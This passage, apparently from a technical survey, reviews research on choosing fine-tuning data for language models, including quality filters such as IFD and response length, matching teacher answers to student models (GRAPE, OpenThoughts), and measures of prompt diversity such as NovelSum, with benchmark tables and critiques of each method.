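Li and colleagues first trained the base model briefly on 1,000 varied examples, so that it could follow instructions a little, and then used it to score the rest. A model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the original Alpaca model, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses when people compared their answers to 100 prompts. With the top 10% of WizardLM, a set with harder machine-written prompts, the result was close to even, at 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses. Training on the lowest-scoring examples produced the worst models. As with AlpaGasus,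 filtering lowered the MMLU score, from 41.7 to 36.5 for Alpaca and from 37.8 to 33.1 for WizardLM.

IFD does not check whether an answer is correct. Other things being equal, it even gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one, because the prompt raises the probability that a knowledgeable model assigns to the right answer.

IFD is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) replaced "average" with "mean" in an example that asked for the average of four numbers. The request was the same, but the example's IFD dropped sharply. Training on either version would presumably teach much the same thing, so a good measure of quality should give them similar scores.

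Fu and colleagues also found that many response tokens barely depend on the prompt, so they add almost no information to IFD. After "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the prompt was. In a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, the prompt changed the log-probability of 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01 when GPT-2 scored them, and of about 28% when larger models did. If the prompt raised the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99, and the example would look excellent even though no part of the answer depended much on the prompt.

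T-SHIRT scores each example using only the half or three quarters of tokens that the prompt affects most. It also scores 30 copies of each example, adding a little random noise to the numbers that represent the words in each copy. It then prioritizes examples whose copies score high on average and vary little.

### Response length

The easiest score to compute is the number of tokens in the response. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest, and on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. Against the LIMA model, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. Most of the longest examples had a ChatGPT rating of only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them.

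An LLM judge biased toward long answers could produce this result by itself, so Zhao and colleagues checked for that. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the longest ones in Alpaca, but models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length, so the preference over LIMA must have another cause. The model trained on the examples ChatGPT scored highest wrote shorter answers, so length may explain more of the win over that model.

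People who were told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on long responses, in 71% of 425 judgements. But they compared it only with the model trained on all of Alpaca, the weakest of the alternatives. With the larger Llama 2 13B, training on LIMA's examples still gave better results than training on Alpaca's longest.

### Comparing the methods

Liu and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the same two pools of examples. The cleaner pool combined 300,000 examples from the training sets of leading open models, and the noisier one had 100,000 from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and two collections with many short answers and simple tasks. They selected 6,000 examples each time and used MT-Bench to test the model trained on them.

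| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT's quality rating (50,000 examples scored) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA's quality scorer (same 50,000) | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's complexity scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality scorer | 6.19 | 5.67 |

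IFD and ChatGPT's rating both did worse than random selection on the noisier pool, where a filter should be most useful. Liu and colleagues found that examples with high perplexity tend to have very short responses, and the same may be true of examples with high IFD in a pool full of short answers. Selecting by token count did almost as well on the noisier pool as the trained quality scorer. On the cleaner pool, the scorer helped only when it had many candidates, and with only 50,000 it did no better than random selection.

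Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, so a later comparison by Fu and colleagues is a useful check. Fu and colleagues used several methods to select 5% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. The columns that exclude school maths are recalculated from their scores.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests | Llama, without school maths | Qwen 2.5 7B, all tests | Qwen, without school maths |
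|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| DEITA | 45.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| T-SHIRT (75% of tokens) | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |

T-SHIRT outperformed the other methods, but choosing the longest responses, which takes almost no compute, beat DEITA and roughly tied with IFD. IFD did far better here than in the earlier test. GPT-4 wrote all the answers in this pool, so few were bad, which makes it safer to use a measure like IFD that ignores correctness.

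Most of the apparent benefit comes from the school maths test, where Qwen scored 33.1 after training on the random sample and 86.5 after training on the IFD selection. A few thousand general demonstrations are unlikely to have destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, so the low score probably reflects how the model formatted its answers. Without that test, the best method beats random selection by about two points on Llama and one on Qwen. Random selection beats the full dataset by one point on Llama and three on Qwen, so part of the usual advantage over the full dataset comes from using less data rather than choosing it well.

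### What the scores measure

The success of such a crude measure as length raises the question of what the cleverer scores are picking up. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano tackled it in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) by training on the whole range of each score, not just the top. They compared four measures:

- the length of the whole example, prompt included
- the response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by that of the prompt
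- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words
- alignment, which is how similar in meaning the prompt and response are, according to a small language model

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, because bins with equal numbers of examples would have given more training text to the bins with longer examples. They then trained a separate model on each bin, using two base models and two datasets of language tasks, for 48 runs in all. If a measure is useful, the high bin should produce the best model and the low bin the worst.

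Response ratio did this most consistently. Its high bin gave clearly lower perplexity on held-out examples, and its judge scores were at the upper end in all four combinations of model and dataset. Alignment looked promising on one dataset, but on the other, FLAN, its middle bin did best. That bin contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples and sorted again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the most aligned examples barely changed the results for response ratio, so part of alignment's apparent value seems to have come from response ratio.

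Their explanation is that the model learns mainly from the response, so for the same number of tokens, a bin with a high response ratio contains more to learn from. This is a good reason to prefer such examples when computing time is limited, but the ratio is little help in judging whether one answer is better than another. Preferring a high ratio also doesn't mean preferring long examples. In FLAN, 85.5% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the bin with the shortest examples overall. For instance, a two-sentence answer to a five-word question is short but has a high ratio, while a one-letter answer to a question about a long passage has a very low one.

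The evidence comes mostly from perplexity rather than the quality of the models' answers. The judge scores overlapped heavily between bins, and each run used a single random seed and a tenth of the data. Necula and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a universal filter because it could undervalue correct short answers.

Another way to judge an example is by its effect on others. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, put each candidate in the prompt as a worked example and measured how much it lowered the IFD of five related but varied examples. They call the reduction in-context influence. Their full score gives more weight to examples that are less similar to the candidate:

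score(a) = average over b of [(1 − similarity of a and b) / 2] × [IFD(b) − IFD(b with a in the prompt)]

Here a is the candidate and b is one of the five related examples. If showing a lowers the IFD of b from 0.80 to 0.70 and their similarity is 0.6, b contributes 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the average.

The score seems to find useful data. On medical questions, models trained on the highest-scoring 30% of examples beat models trained on a random 30% in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 20 points.

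Han and Huang also tested the assumption behind IFD that difficult examples are the most helpful. Their abstract describes the correlation between difficulty and influence as negative, but they report positive figures of 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. The link nearly disappears at the top of the ranking, which matters more for filtering. Only 10% and 14% of the most difficult tenth of examples were also in the most influential tenth, and chance alone would give 10%. IFD is therefore a poor way to find the examples that help most with other examples.

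*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses worked examples for almost the opposite purpose. For each candidate, it shows the model the most similar example in the dataset, then keeps the candidates whose loss rises most, on the reasoning that these expose a weakness in the model. A model trained on 520 Alpaca examples chosen this way beat one trained on the full set, as judged by GPT-4. The previous method keeps examples that help the model with others, yet both methods reportedly beat training on the full dataset. Each may find something valuable, or both may mainly avoid the same weak or repetitive examples, which many different rules could do.

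Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tested more directly whether a dataset's scores predict the performance of models trained on it. They trained several base models on a range of public datasets, scored each dataset, and calculated how well the scores correlated with performance in six subject areas. Existing measures of quality and diversity either predicted performance in only a few areas or were inconsistent, with higher scores accompanying better results in one case and worse results in another.

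Liang and colleagues did better by comparing each dataset with a sample of text from the target subject. Their score measures the overall distance between the two sets, and it was the only one that correlated above 0.70 with results in each of maths, science and medicine. No score worked well for finance or law. If closeness to the target predicts results better than any general rating, a single number for quality is not enough, because it doesn't account for what the developer wants the model to do.

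### How filters go wrong

A filter passes on the preferences of the model behind it. When ChatGPT picks the training data and GPT-4 judges the result, a preference they share affects which examples are kept and then raises the trained model's score. The earlier evidence that LLM judges weigh style far more than correctness makes this a serious problem. Zhao and colleagues showed how easily responses can be changed to suit a judge. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite their 1,000 long responses, suggesting that it add detail, bullet points or "comprehensive words". Models trained on the rewritten set beat those trained on LIMA's examples in 59.9% of comparisons and lost 20.2%. Some of the answers may have been better, but the instructions also describe what many judges are known to favour.

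Preferring long answers also has a downside for users. A model trained only on long responses gets no examples of questions that deserve a short one. A question about the capital of Tanzania needs only a word or two in reply, but a filter based on length would remove that reply regardless of its quality.

Filters can also remove whole types of request, because they score examples one at a time without accounting for how many of each type are left. Alpaca had only 718 coding examples, and AlpaGasus kept 85 of them, a loss of 88%, compared with 82% for the whole dataset. AlpaGasus did at least as well as Alpaca on 22 of 29 skills in one test, but coding was among the seven where it had no advantage. Chen and colleagues attributed this to filtering without regard for the balance between skills.

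IFD has a stronger bias of this kind. In Alpaca, the most common requests were for stories, lists and explanations of concepts among the top 5% of examples, and for rewriting, editing, classifying and translating sentences among the bottom 5%. The prompts in the bottom group contain much of the answer, so these examples score low even when the response is perfect. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that IFD finds tasks that need creativity and deep understanding. But users often ask for edits and translations, and a developer who keeps only the top 5% will have few examples of either.

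Filtering seems to hurt a model's ability to follow precise instructions most. Han and Huang tested their models on requests that software can check, such as a limit on length or a required keyword. Models trained on the full dataset beat every filtered version in all four combinations of base model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, the full dataset scored 48.8, compared with 42.4 for their own filter, 42.3 for IFD and 36.9 for DEITA. Each filter kept 10% of the data, and without a random 10% for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from poor selection and how much from having fewer examples.

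## Matching responses to the model being trained

Two models may not learn equally well from the same answer, even one that a judge rates highly, because it may be close to what one model would write and far from anything the other would. This matters most when other models write the demonstrations, because a developer can then choose among many teachers (the models that write the answers) for one student (the model being trained). Several groups have found that a weaker teacher, or an answer to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, can work better than the usual choice of the strongest teacher available.

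### Why an unlikely response can be a poor lesson

Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, one in small steps, much as the student model would write it, and one using an elegant trick that the student would almost never produce. A judge may prefer the trick, but it is harder for the student to imitate. At each token, training raises the student's raw score for the demonstrator's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. The increase is about ten times as large for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.9, because 1 − p is 0.99 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

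A student model needs some correction to learn anything, but strong corrections may teach it the wrong thing. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) warns that when a teacher favours tokens to which the student assigns almost no probability, the correction may not carry over to other contexts. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, add that a base model's habits come from a vast amount of text, whereas fine-tuning uses relatively few examples. Pulling the model far from those habits with so little data could make it forget things or pick up chance patterns.

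### GRAPE: keeping the likeliest answer

Zhang and colleagues' method, GRAPE, has four steps:

1. Collect several good responses to each prompt, from existing datasets or by sampling from various models.
2. Run the base model over each response to get its probability given the prompt.
3. Keep the response with the highest probability.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the chosen responses in the usual way.

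The most likely response is the one with the lowest total loss before training starts. Each extra token adds to that loss, so a 100-token answer will usually score as more likely than a 200-token answer that is equally predictable per token, unless the software averages the loss over tokens.

GRAPE is compatible with instruction-following difficulty (IFD), even though IFD favours answers that the prompt does little to predict. Developers use IFD to choose which prompts to train on, whereas with GRAPE they keep all the prompts and choose between rival answers to each one. A developer could therefore want hard questions with answers that look familiar to the model.

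Zhang and colleagues first tried GRAPE on about 80,800 maths, coding and logic prompts. Six models wrote new solutions, and a filter removed those with wrong final answers. The table gives average scores on maths and coding tests.

| Student | Original solutions | Solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher | Three times as many, chosen at random | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
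| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE won every comparison, but its lead of 11.6 points over the original solutions on Qwen is probably overstated. Two of the nine scores behind the 45.1 are identical to those for Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that test, the lead is 7.4 points.

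For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 prompts that each had at least two different responses in the public training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The responses came from the fine-tuning set and the preference data. From the preference data, they used only the preferred response in each comparison.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
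|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest response (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random response | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely response | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Response from the fine-tuning set | 350,400 | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| All responses to these prompts | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Full Tülu 3 fine-tuning set | 939,000 | 32.4 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Everything combined | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

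The random and least likely responses are the most informative controls, because the prompts and the number of examples stay the same. All three student models did best when trained on the most likely responses and worst when trained on the least likely. (The published results label the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake.)

The comparison with the full Tülu 3 set doesn't isolate the effect of GRAPE's selection rule, because GRAPE's pool also included responses from the preference data. Picking responses at random from this wider pool beat using the fine-tuning responses by 2.3 to 3.2 points, and picking the most likely ones added another 2.5 to 3.8. So the selection rule accounts for only about half of GRAPE's advantage over the fine-tuning responses.

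The averages also include AlpacaEval 2 twice, once with and once without its correction for length. On the other four tests, which have right answers, GRAPE beat random responses by 3.2 points for Llama, 3.9 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen, so its gain doesn't come only from a judge's preferences.

The explanation is less certain than the result. If unlikely responses hurt because they force large changes, the student's weights should move further when it trains on them. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance for the least and most likely responses and found a difference of less than 0.5% for every student. For Llama, the distances were 8.202 and 8.196. These measurements give the theory almost no support, though total distance is a crude measure because it depends heavily on the number and size of the training steps and ignores their direction.

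### Stronger models as teachers

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already compared whole teacher models, rather than single answers, in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts, and trained five small base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on each teacher's answers. GPT models judged the students' answers on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

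Larger teachers often did no better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B generally beat the 405B version. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox and compare it to giving primary school children a university textbook.

The paradox does not always hold. When the larger Llama 3.1 8B was the student, its average score was 21.6 with Qwen 2.5 7B as the teacher, 21.1 with the 14B version, 20.1 with the 32B and 31.0 with the 72B. The 72B was by far the best teacher of all. The small differences among the other three could be noise, since retraining one student on four random samples of the prompts gave averages from 12.5 to 13.4.

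GPT-4 was a surprisingly bad teacher. On a second set of prompts, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.7 after training on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 after training on Qwen 2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges penalized GPT-4's shorter answers. If so, the gap reflects the judges' preferences more than how well the student learned.

The evidence is better for compatibility within model families. Gemma 2 2B learned best from the answers of its own instruction-tuned version, and less well from those of much larger Gemma and Qwen models. Google had already trained that version as an assistant, so it could give better answers than the base model in similar wording.

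To predict the best teacher without training on every candidate's answers, Xu and colleagues proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here r is the average score the teacher's answers get from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. L is the student's average loss on those answers, and β, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much a poor fit lowers the score. A teacher with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0 gets 12 / 4 = 3.0. One with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.7 gets 10 / 3.1 = 3.2, so it ranks higher under CAR.

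CAR's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with their actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reward alone reached 0.871, so accounting for compatibility added very little. With a weaker reward model, it didn't help: the average was 0.804 for the reward alone and 0.798 for CAR. The student's perplexity on the answers alone had a correlation of only 0.432. These results show that a teacher's size is a poor guide to its ranking, but a good general measure of answer quality still predicted most of the ranking.

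### OpenThoughts: testing each step of a recipe

The OpenThoughts project builds public training data for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find which steps in making such data matter. They varied one step at a time, produced 31,600 examples with each option, and trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on each set. They kept the option with the best average on eight maths, coding and science tests before moving to the next step. They held out four more tests to check that the recipe hadn't merely adapted to the first eight.

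The choice of questions mattered a lot. Using the best two sources of coding questions gave an average score of 41.3, while spreading the same number of questions over 16 sources gave 36.4. Choosing questions that a language model rated as hard or answered at length improved results by about 4 to 6 points over choosing at random. Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so a limited set of questions could still produce a large dataset.

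Filtering the answers, however, did not clearly beat training on all of them. For each filter, the team started from 63,200 question-answer pairs and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. The average maths score was 41.6 with a random half, 41.1 with the shortest answers, and 40.0 with answers that a GPT model judged correct. Some filters did better in coding and science. One possible reason for the lack of a clear gain is that a correctness check removes many of the hardest questions, where the teacher fails most often. A long attempt with a wrong final answer can also contain plenty of sound reasoning.

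In an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, filtering the examples by checking their answers lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student model from 45.0 to 41.9, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. Testing a filter on one small model is therefore not enough to judge its value.

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 averaged higher across 12 tests, 65.3 to 64.2. They conclude that better models aren't necessarily better teachers. Averaging the models' scores by subject makes the result less surprising.

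| | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own maths score | 88.1 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Student's maths score after training on its maths answers | 64.8 | 71.6 | 49.0 |
| Teacher's own coding score | 58.8 | 59.9 | 2.2 |
| Student's coding score after training on its coding answers | 27.2 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

QwQ was slightly better than R1 at both maths and coding, and R1's overall lead came mostly from science. But QwQ's lead over R1 as a maths teacher is much larger than its lead at maths itself. This may be partly because QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, but Guha and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with a student from another family.

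Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a better example of a strong model that teaches badly. It was nearly as good at maths as the other two, but its student scored 15.8 points lower than R1's. (Its coding scores are low because it often left out the markers that the test software needs to find the code.)

Scores rose as the team increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600, and each improvement to the recipe generally raised scores at a given size. The final dataset had 1.2 million examples. On many tests, scores kept rising up to about a million examples, although they levelled off on two of the easier maths tests and did not improve on a set of very hard expert questions. The finished model averaged 55.3 on the 12 tests, up from 24.0 before training.

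### Perplexity across a thousand models

GRAPE compares answers to the same prompt. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a similar rule works for whole datasets. They ran 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 finished, on 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion weights, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. They varied the dataset (ten, covering chat, coding, maths and older language tasks), the number of examples (1,000 or 20,000), the number of passes through the data, and whether training changed all the weights or only a small adapter. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks.

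Across many models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to improve it more. Average length was only modestly related to the gains. Similarity in wording and meaning between the training data and the test barely predicted them (correlation 0.112, not statistically significant).

That seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that closeness to the target subject was the best predictor. But Harada and colleagues also found that maths data helped most with maths, and coding data with coding. Their similarity score, which uses a small language model to match words between texts, may have been too crude to capture this.

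Ten datasets are also a small sample for a general law about perplexity. Three came from FLAN, which made models worse at most tasks and has many answers only a few words long. Liu and colleagues found that short answers tend to have high perplexity, so part of the pattern may reflect a difference between chatty and terse data.

In the same experiments, models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than those trained on 1,000. *LIMA*'s hand-picked examples gave smaller gains than the same number from Alpaca or UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT.

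### Whether likely answers teach anything new

One objection to GRAPE is that the student learns little from answers to which it already assigns high probability. The closest match would be the student's own output, and Zhang and colleagues tested something similar. They fine-tuned a base model on good solutions, used it to generate new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The copies did worse than models trained on the original solutions in every case. Average scores fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral 7B, from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.3 to 15.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions, though the fine-tuned models may also have made more mistakes than the original teachers.

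GRAPE avoids this by choosing only among answers from other sources, most of them stronger than the student. The students did get better at difficult tasks. On hard programming problems, Llama scored 19.4 with GRAPE and 13.3 with random responses, while Mistral scored 18.3 and 11.1. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, GRAPE's lead over random responses was at most 1.4 points. The method seems to help a model use its existing knowledge more than it teaches new knowledge.

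When fine-tuning is meant to teach new facts, GRAPE's rule could preserve the base model's mistakes unless answers are checked for correctness. If a base model wrongly associates Tanzania's capital with Dar es Salaam, it will give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and GRAPE will choose the wrong answer if both are available. The maths and coding experiment guarded against this by filtering for correct final answers.

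OpenThoughts shows that an unfamiliar way of answering can be worth learning too. Guha and colleagues removed the passages where the teacher's output expresses doubt and rechecks earlier work, which shortened the average chain of thought from 11,593 tokens to 328. The student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. A rule that picked the answer with the highest total probability would probably have picked the short versions.

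### Fit to one model and quality for all

A response can be good training data for any student model because it is correct and clear, or for one particular student because it is close to what that student would write. Researchers can test which explanation applies by training different students on the same sets of responses and checking whether the ranking of the sets changes. If the same set ranks best for every student, fit to the student doesn't explain its advantage.

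Much of the evidence suggests that training data that is good for one model is also good for most others. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 72B were among the best teachers for every student model they tested. Harada and colleagues found that five underlying patterns explained over 90% of the variation in how datasets affected different models. The OpenThoughts data also worked well outside the Qwen family. After training on 100,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 43.2 to 83.8 on a set of competition maths problems, and Qwen improved from 70.6 to 89.0.

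But some results depend on the student. For example, Gemma learned better from teachers in its own family. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) collected answers from 30 models and trained six students on them. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. The paper got good results by choosing among verified answers based on how hard they would be for each student to learn.

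GRAPE's controls don't show whether the responses it selects suit a particular model or would be better training data for any model, because none of them trains one model on the responses chosen for another. If Mistral learned just as well from the responses chosen for Llama, high probability under a base model would be a general sign of clear, conventional writing, or of answers in a more uniform style, and the same responses could be used for every model.

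If responses must closely fit the model being trained, a developer has to choose the data again for each new base model. Rerunning GRAPE takes little compute when the candidate answers already exist, but generating long reasoning from many teachers takes a lot. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reduces that compute by selecting the teacher whose answers have the lowest average loss under the student in their first tokens, so most teachers don't have to generate full solutions.

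## Diversity of prompts and tasks

Most researchers recommend a diverse set of prompts, but they use "diverse" to mean at least three things. The prompts can differ in task, such as summarizing, translating or writing code. Within one task, they can differ in topic, for example by asking for summaries of contracts, football reports and medical papers. They can also differ only in wording, as in "Summarize this contract" and "Give me the gist of this contract".

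A dataset can be very diverse in one way and barely diverse in another. LIMA's wikiHow examples, for instance, cover many topics but only one kind of task.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) provides the cleanest test. It trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, replacing letters in a string. Each prompt contains a rule and a string. Given the rule "aa → bac" and the string "caaba", the model should replace the first "aa" to get "cbacba". The rule works like an instruction and the string like the text a user wants edited, so the researchers could vary the two separately.

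Every model trained on a million examples, and only the number of different rules those examples covered varied. The models were then tested on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they had seen each training rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules did learn to, even when each rule appeared in only a handful of examples.

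Spreading the budget over more rules probably helps because it makes memorizing harder. With 100 rules, a model can get a low loss by learning 100 separate habits, such as writing "bac" wherever it sees "aa", without working out what the arrow means. When there are thousands of rules, one general procedure is easier to learn than thousands of habits. Another example of a rule the model has mastered adds almost nothing, but the first example of a new rule produces a high loss if the model has only memorized the old ones. This is an interpretation. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges having no theory to explain its results.

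Even with a large number of training rules, models trained only on rules involving letters in repeated blocks, such as "aaabbbccc", learned to apply new rules of that type but got none of the less regular ones right. The same happened with repeated patterns ("abcabc") and with mirrored ones ("abccba"). Mixing all three types helped, provided there were more than 500 rules, but mixing just the first two didn't. By analogy, thousands of how-to questions may teach a model little about other kinds of requests.

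Varying the strings, the nearest equivalent here to varying the topic within a task, also helped. In one test, the letters that the rule targeted could appear from 1 to 20 times in the string. With 500 rules, models trained on a single number of appearances scored at most 0.07 out of 1, while a model trained on a mix of five numbers scored 0.62. With 200 rules, even the model trained on the mix scored zero.

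Real datasets are also lopsided, with far more examples of some tasks than others. Zhang, Wang and Charton imitated this by making a few rules very common and the rest rare. Models trained on 10,000 rules or more still performed well. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once the imbalance passed a certain point, presumably because too few rules still had enough examples to be useful.

The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 don't carry over to real assistants, because those start from a base model that has already seen many tasks. But the general pattern also appeared when the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, on 40,000 examples of replacing a word and then encrypting the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When the examples contained few different instructions, the model handled only the cases where there was nothing to replace, but it learned the whole task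 when they contained more.

### Mixing other subjects into real training data

Zhang, Wang and Charton also tested whether a model specialized in one subject benefits from training on examples from other subjects. They trained DeepSeek-Coder, a base model for programming with 6.7 billion weights, on machine-written coding problems, and replaced some of these with general requests from Alpaca or worked reasoning problems. They averaged the scores over two sets of programming problems and stricter versions of both.

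| Training data | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 coding | 64.2 |
| 18,000 coding, 2,000 Alpaca | 67.1 |
| 15,000 coding, 5,000 Alpaca | 64.5 |
| 75,000 coding | 66.4 |
| 72,500 coding, 1,250 Alpaca, 1,250 reasoning | 68.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding data with general requests improved the model's coding, and the mixed set of 20,000 examples did slightly better than 75,000 coding examples. Replacing a quarter gave almost no benefit. These differences are small, however, and the gain from replacing a tenth appeared only on HumanEval, one of the two problem sets. The score there rose from 62.2 to 68.3, which is ten more correct answers out of 164. On the other set, it fell from 75.7 to 75.4.

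The researchers concluded that diversity matters more than quantity for a general assistant. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, and on mixtures of UltraInteract and OpenOrca, which covers a much wider range of requests. The model trained on 20,000 mixed examples averaged 44.9 across all tests, compared with 41.7 for the model trained on 80,000 UltraInteract examples. The result is less clear when the tests of instruction following are separated from the others.

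| Training data | Instruction following | All other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 40.8 | 51.9 |

On the other tests, mostly maths, coding and knowledge, quadrupling the UltraInteract data helped more than adding OpenOrca did. OpenOrca mainly improved instruction following, a skill missing from UltraInteract that more maths and coding problems didn't improve at all.

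### Measuring diversity

The number of rules is a natural measure of diversity in an artificial task, but real prompts aren't labeled with the number of tasks they contain. Most measures therefore use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so researchers can treat each example as a point in space and measure the distance between any two.

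In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing measures of diversity. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using a range of selection methods without filtering for quality. They trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset, scored the models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and calculated how well each measure correlated with the scores. They then did the same with 25 datasets and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows six of the existing measures and their own, NovelSum.

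| Measure | What it calculates | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of different words within each example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance from each example to the closest other one | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Total distance | Sum of the distances between all pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | How close the whole pool is to the chosen examples | 0.77 | 0.08 |
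| Cluster inertia | How widely examples spread around the centres of their groups | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Partition entropy | How evenly the examples cover groups of similar ones in the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Distances weighted by closeness and crowding | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The other five measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.84 on Llama. Each of the weaker ones has a flaw. Word counts barely differ between good and bad datasets, since most examples use a wide vocabulary. Distant pairs dominate the total distance, so it can be high for a dataset full of near-duplicates. Facility location measures how well the chosen examples represent the pool but not how much they differ from one another.

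Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to avoid these problems:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / rᵢⱼ)^α × σⱼ^β × dᵢⱼ

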